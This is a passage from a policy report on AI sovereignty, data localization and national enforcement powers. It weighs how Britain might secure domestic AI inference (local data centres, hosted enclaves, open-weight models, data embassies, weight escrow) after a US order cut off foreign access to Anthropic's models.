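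Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU before selling there. Authorities can also restrict a system or impose fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European office or assets. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, more than €90 million in total, and it appears to have paid none of it. The EU can probably put the most pressure on the Toronto recruiter through the recruiter's client in Dublin, which has its own duties under the Act and can switch to another recruiter.

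#### China's power to block

Article 20 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI requires the cyberspace regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures" against services from abroad that break Chinese law. The agencies can block a service's web addresses and get app stores to drop it, without the provider's help. Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the rules took effect.

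A government can block a service without relying on a fine, a representative or a foreign court. However, a virtual private network or a reseller can disguise the traffic that the block is meant to stop. Blocking also requires the government to run a national filtering system, which it can use just as easily against a newspaper.

### How often people get round a block

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italian interest in tools for getting round censorship rose sharply. The study suggests that a block can disrupt work for a few days before motivated users find a way round it.

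Honglin Bao, Mengyi Sun and Misha Teplitskiy looked for signs of ChatGPT's writing style in scientific papers. They estimated that it had been used in about 12.6% of new papers by August 2023, and found more use in countries where it was officially unavailable, including China and Russia, than elsewhere. A test based on word choice will make some mistakes. Scientists who do not write in English at home also have more reason to use ChatGPT, but among Asian countries with similar language needs, the researchers found more use where it was available. The restriction therefore probably reduced use but did not come close to stopping it.

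Nobody seems to have measured how often companies secretly break localization rules, and TikTok's case shows how hard that would be. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban* that TikTok had repeatedly told the Irish regulator it did not store European data in China. The regulator found out that TikTok had stored some there when the company admitted it.

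Other companies have defied the rules openly. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not keeping Russians' data in Russia, but in 2021 it fined Facebook and Twitter roughly $200,000 each instead of blocking them. Courts can also delay enforcement. Reuters reported that Irish courts let TikTok's transfers continue during its appeal, because the risk to users was limited and the harm to TikTok from stopping would be almost impossible to quantify.

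### Costs and security

Localization is expensive, though its exact cost is unknown. ITIF, the American think tank that criticised the 2024 cloud proposal, estimated that each one-point rise on its index of data restrictions lowers a country's trade output by 7% and its productivity by 2.9% over five years. But ITIF campaigns against such laws, and countries that pass them may differ in other ways that hurt trade. A team led by the economist Mert Demirer used cloud-computing records and found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American ones. This is better evidence, but it covers the whole GDPR, which is partly meant to make companies keep less data.

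Anthropic's published pricing, for example, adds 10% to keep inference in the United States. Doing so probably costs more in countries with less computing power and more expensive electricity.

The effect on security is mixed. Peter Swire and DeBrae Kennedy-Mayo argued that localization would weaken 13 of the 14 groups of security controls in a standard list, mainly by making it harder to share information about attacks and buy foreign security services. They considered likely effects and did not count actual breaches. Keeping data at home makes it easier for a country's own courts and inspectors to reach, but foreign law can still apply if the provider is foreign. In June 2025 a director of Microsoft France told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data.

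War can make localization dangerous. Ukraine required government data to stay on local servers until parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Officials then moved the data to foreign clouds before missiles could destroy the only copies.

### Why allies wanted their own inference

Before June 2026, governments that wanted inference at home worried mostly about foreigners reading their data. After that, they also worried about losing access to the model. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey compare this with the history of satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski expect foreign control of AI to lead countries to build their own systems in the same way. They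 expect even less trust this time, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders as well as governments.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis accepts that Europe is dependent but rejects the popular account of the order. He argues that Washington wanted the models offline for everyone, and that the order singled out foreigners because export law gave officials no clear way to cover Americans. He also thinks Europe would be wrong to give up such models, because its hospitals and banks need them to find weaknesses in their own software. Both points seem right, but the first is not much comfort, because a hospital that loses its model overnight has the same problem whether or not anyone meant to harm it.

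Almost no country can become fully independent in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that training a single leading model will cost between $1 billion and $3 billion by late 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and needs at least 130 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts. They also cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, usually an American one. A new national data centre may therefore only replace one form of dependence on the US with another.

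They recommend that governments aim to control inference instead, which they think would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A government would run open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines for its most important work, and keep using foreign models for the rest. It would store the weights itself, because the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026 and might close off the places that distribute them. It would also practise switching to its domestic machines before an emergency.

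### A British buyer and an American seller

Suppose Britain decides that AI used by its hospitals and power companies must run on British soil. It has four main options.

| Arrangement | What is in Britain | What an American order could stop | What Britain would have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| API from the United States | Nothing | All use, at once | Saved answers |
| American company's data centre in Britain | Chips and closed weights | All use, at once | Data kept in Britain, but no model |
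| Closed model in a locked enclave on British-owned machines | Chips and encrypted weights | Use, once the key expires | Chips that can run another model |
| Open-weight model on British-owned machines | Chips and open weights | New chips and updates to American software | A working model |

The second option would satisfy most localization laws but would not protect against a loss of service. In June, businesses that used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the order applied to Anthropic rather than to particular data centers. A British law that required only local servers would therefore keep patients' notes in Britain, but a similar order could still cut off the model.

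The fourth option gives Britain the most security, and running one copy of the model would be fairly cheap. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $1.1 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its service in 2025, 64 chips could generate about 6 billion tokens a day, or roughly twenty 500-token answers for each of Britain's about 550,000 civil servants. Kimi K3 is larger than DeepSeek's model and probably slower. AI agents use far more text than people asking questions. At a million tokens per task, the same chips could do only about 6,000 tasks a day. The larger budget that Woodward and Rogoyski suggest would pay for several sites, staff and enough capacity for agents.

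But Britain would be relying on a Chinese model that has weak safeguards and is a few months behind the best American models on hacking tasks. It would be a reasonable backup for summarising notes and checking code, but less satisfactory for defending a power grid against an attacker with the latest closed model.

The United States would rank these options in almost the reverse order. The API keeps the chips and weights in the United States and lets the provider watch for misuse. Every option that gives Britain more security puts chips, and in two cases closed weights, where the United States has less control over them. A chip in Britain can be resold, and someone who steals a copy of the weights can keep it forever. Export controls on chips and weights exist to prevent both.

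For Britain the risk is fairly small, and current rules allow most of this. Britain is not one of the five countries singled out in November, and closed weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. The same bargain is harder for a country that also does business with China. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for American agreement to a five-gigawatt AI campus.

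But offering Britain only API access would push it towards open-weight models. An ally has less reason to switch to them if it can run a closed American model under agreed conditions.

### Enclaves, data embassies and contracts

The most promising compromise is a hosted enclave, a protected part of a processor that decrypts the model's weights only while running the model and can prove to the developer which software it is running. Britain would own the machines and keep its data, and the American developer would keep the weights secret from the machines' operators. Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' own premises since 2025, including on machines with no internet connection.

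Control of the key is the important issue. If the enclave needs permission from California every morning, Britain is hardly better off than with an API. If the key never expires, the United States has given up its power to withdraw the model. A 90-day key would give a British hospital three months to move to another model, and would still let the developer end access if Britain broke the agreement. The developer could not stop misuse immediately, so a 90-day key would suit a trusted hospital better than an unknown customer.

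Enclaves also offer the least protection against whoever controls the building. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors, and use them to undermine Nvidia's version. An enclave can therefore keep closed weights from a curious technician, but it is a poor defence against a host government determined to copy them, so the United States would still have to trust Britain not to do so.

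A data embassy instead protects servers that a government keeps in another country. Estonia has kept copies of important government data in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty that protects the servers from search, much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. A small country could do the same with chips and an open-weight model, using another country's cheaper power and keeping the service running if an enemy bombed its own data centres. But the host country could cut off the electricity, and the small country would still need someone to sell it the chips, which an American export order could prevent despite the treaty.

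Contracts cost less than either option but give weaker protection. A provider can promise notice before it withdraws a model, help with moving to another one and compensation for an interruption, but it cannot promise to defy an order from its own government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate published criteria, consultation before a cut-off and exemptions for allies.

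Britain could also ask the developer to leave a copy of the weights with a neutral third party, who would release it if the service stopped. If that copy were in the United States, the US government could forbid its release as an export. For the promise of release to be believable, the copy and its decryption key would have to be in Britain before the dispute began, and the United States would have to accept the risk of losing control of the weights.
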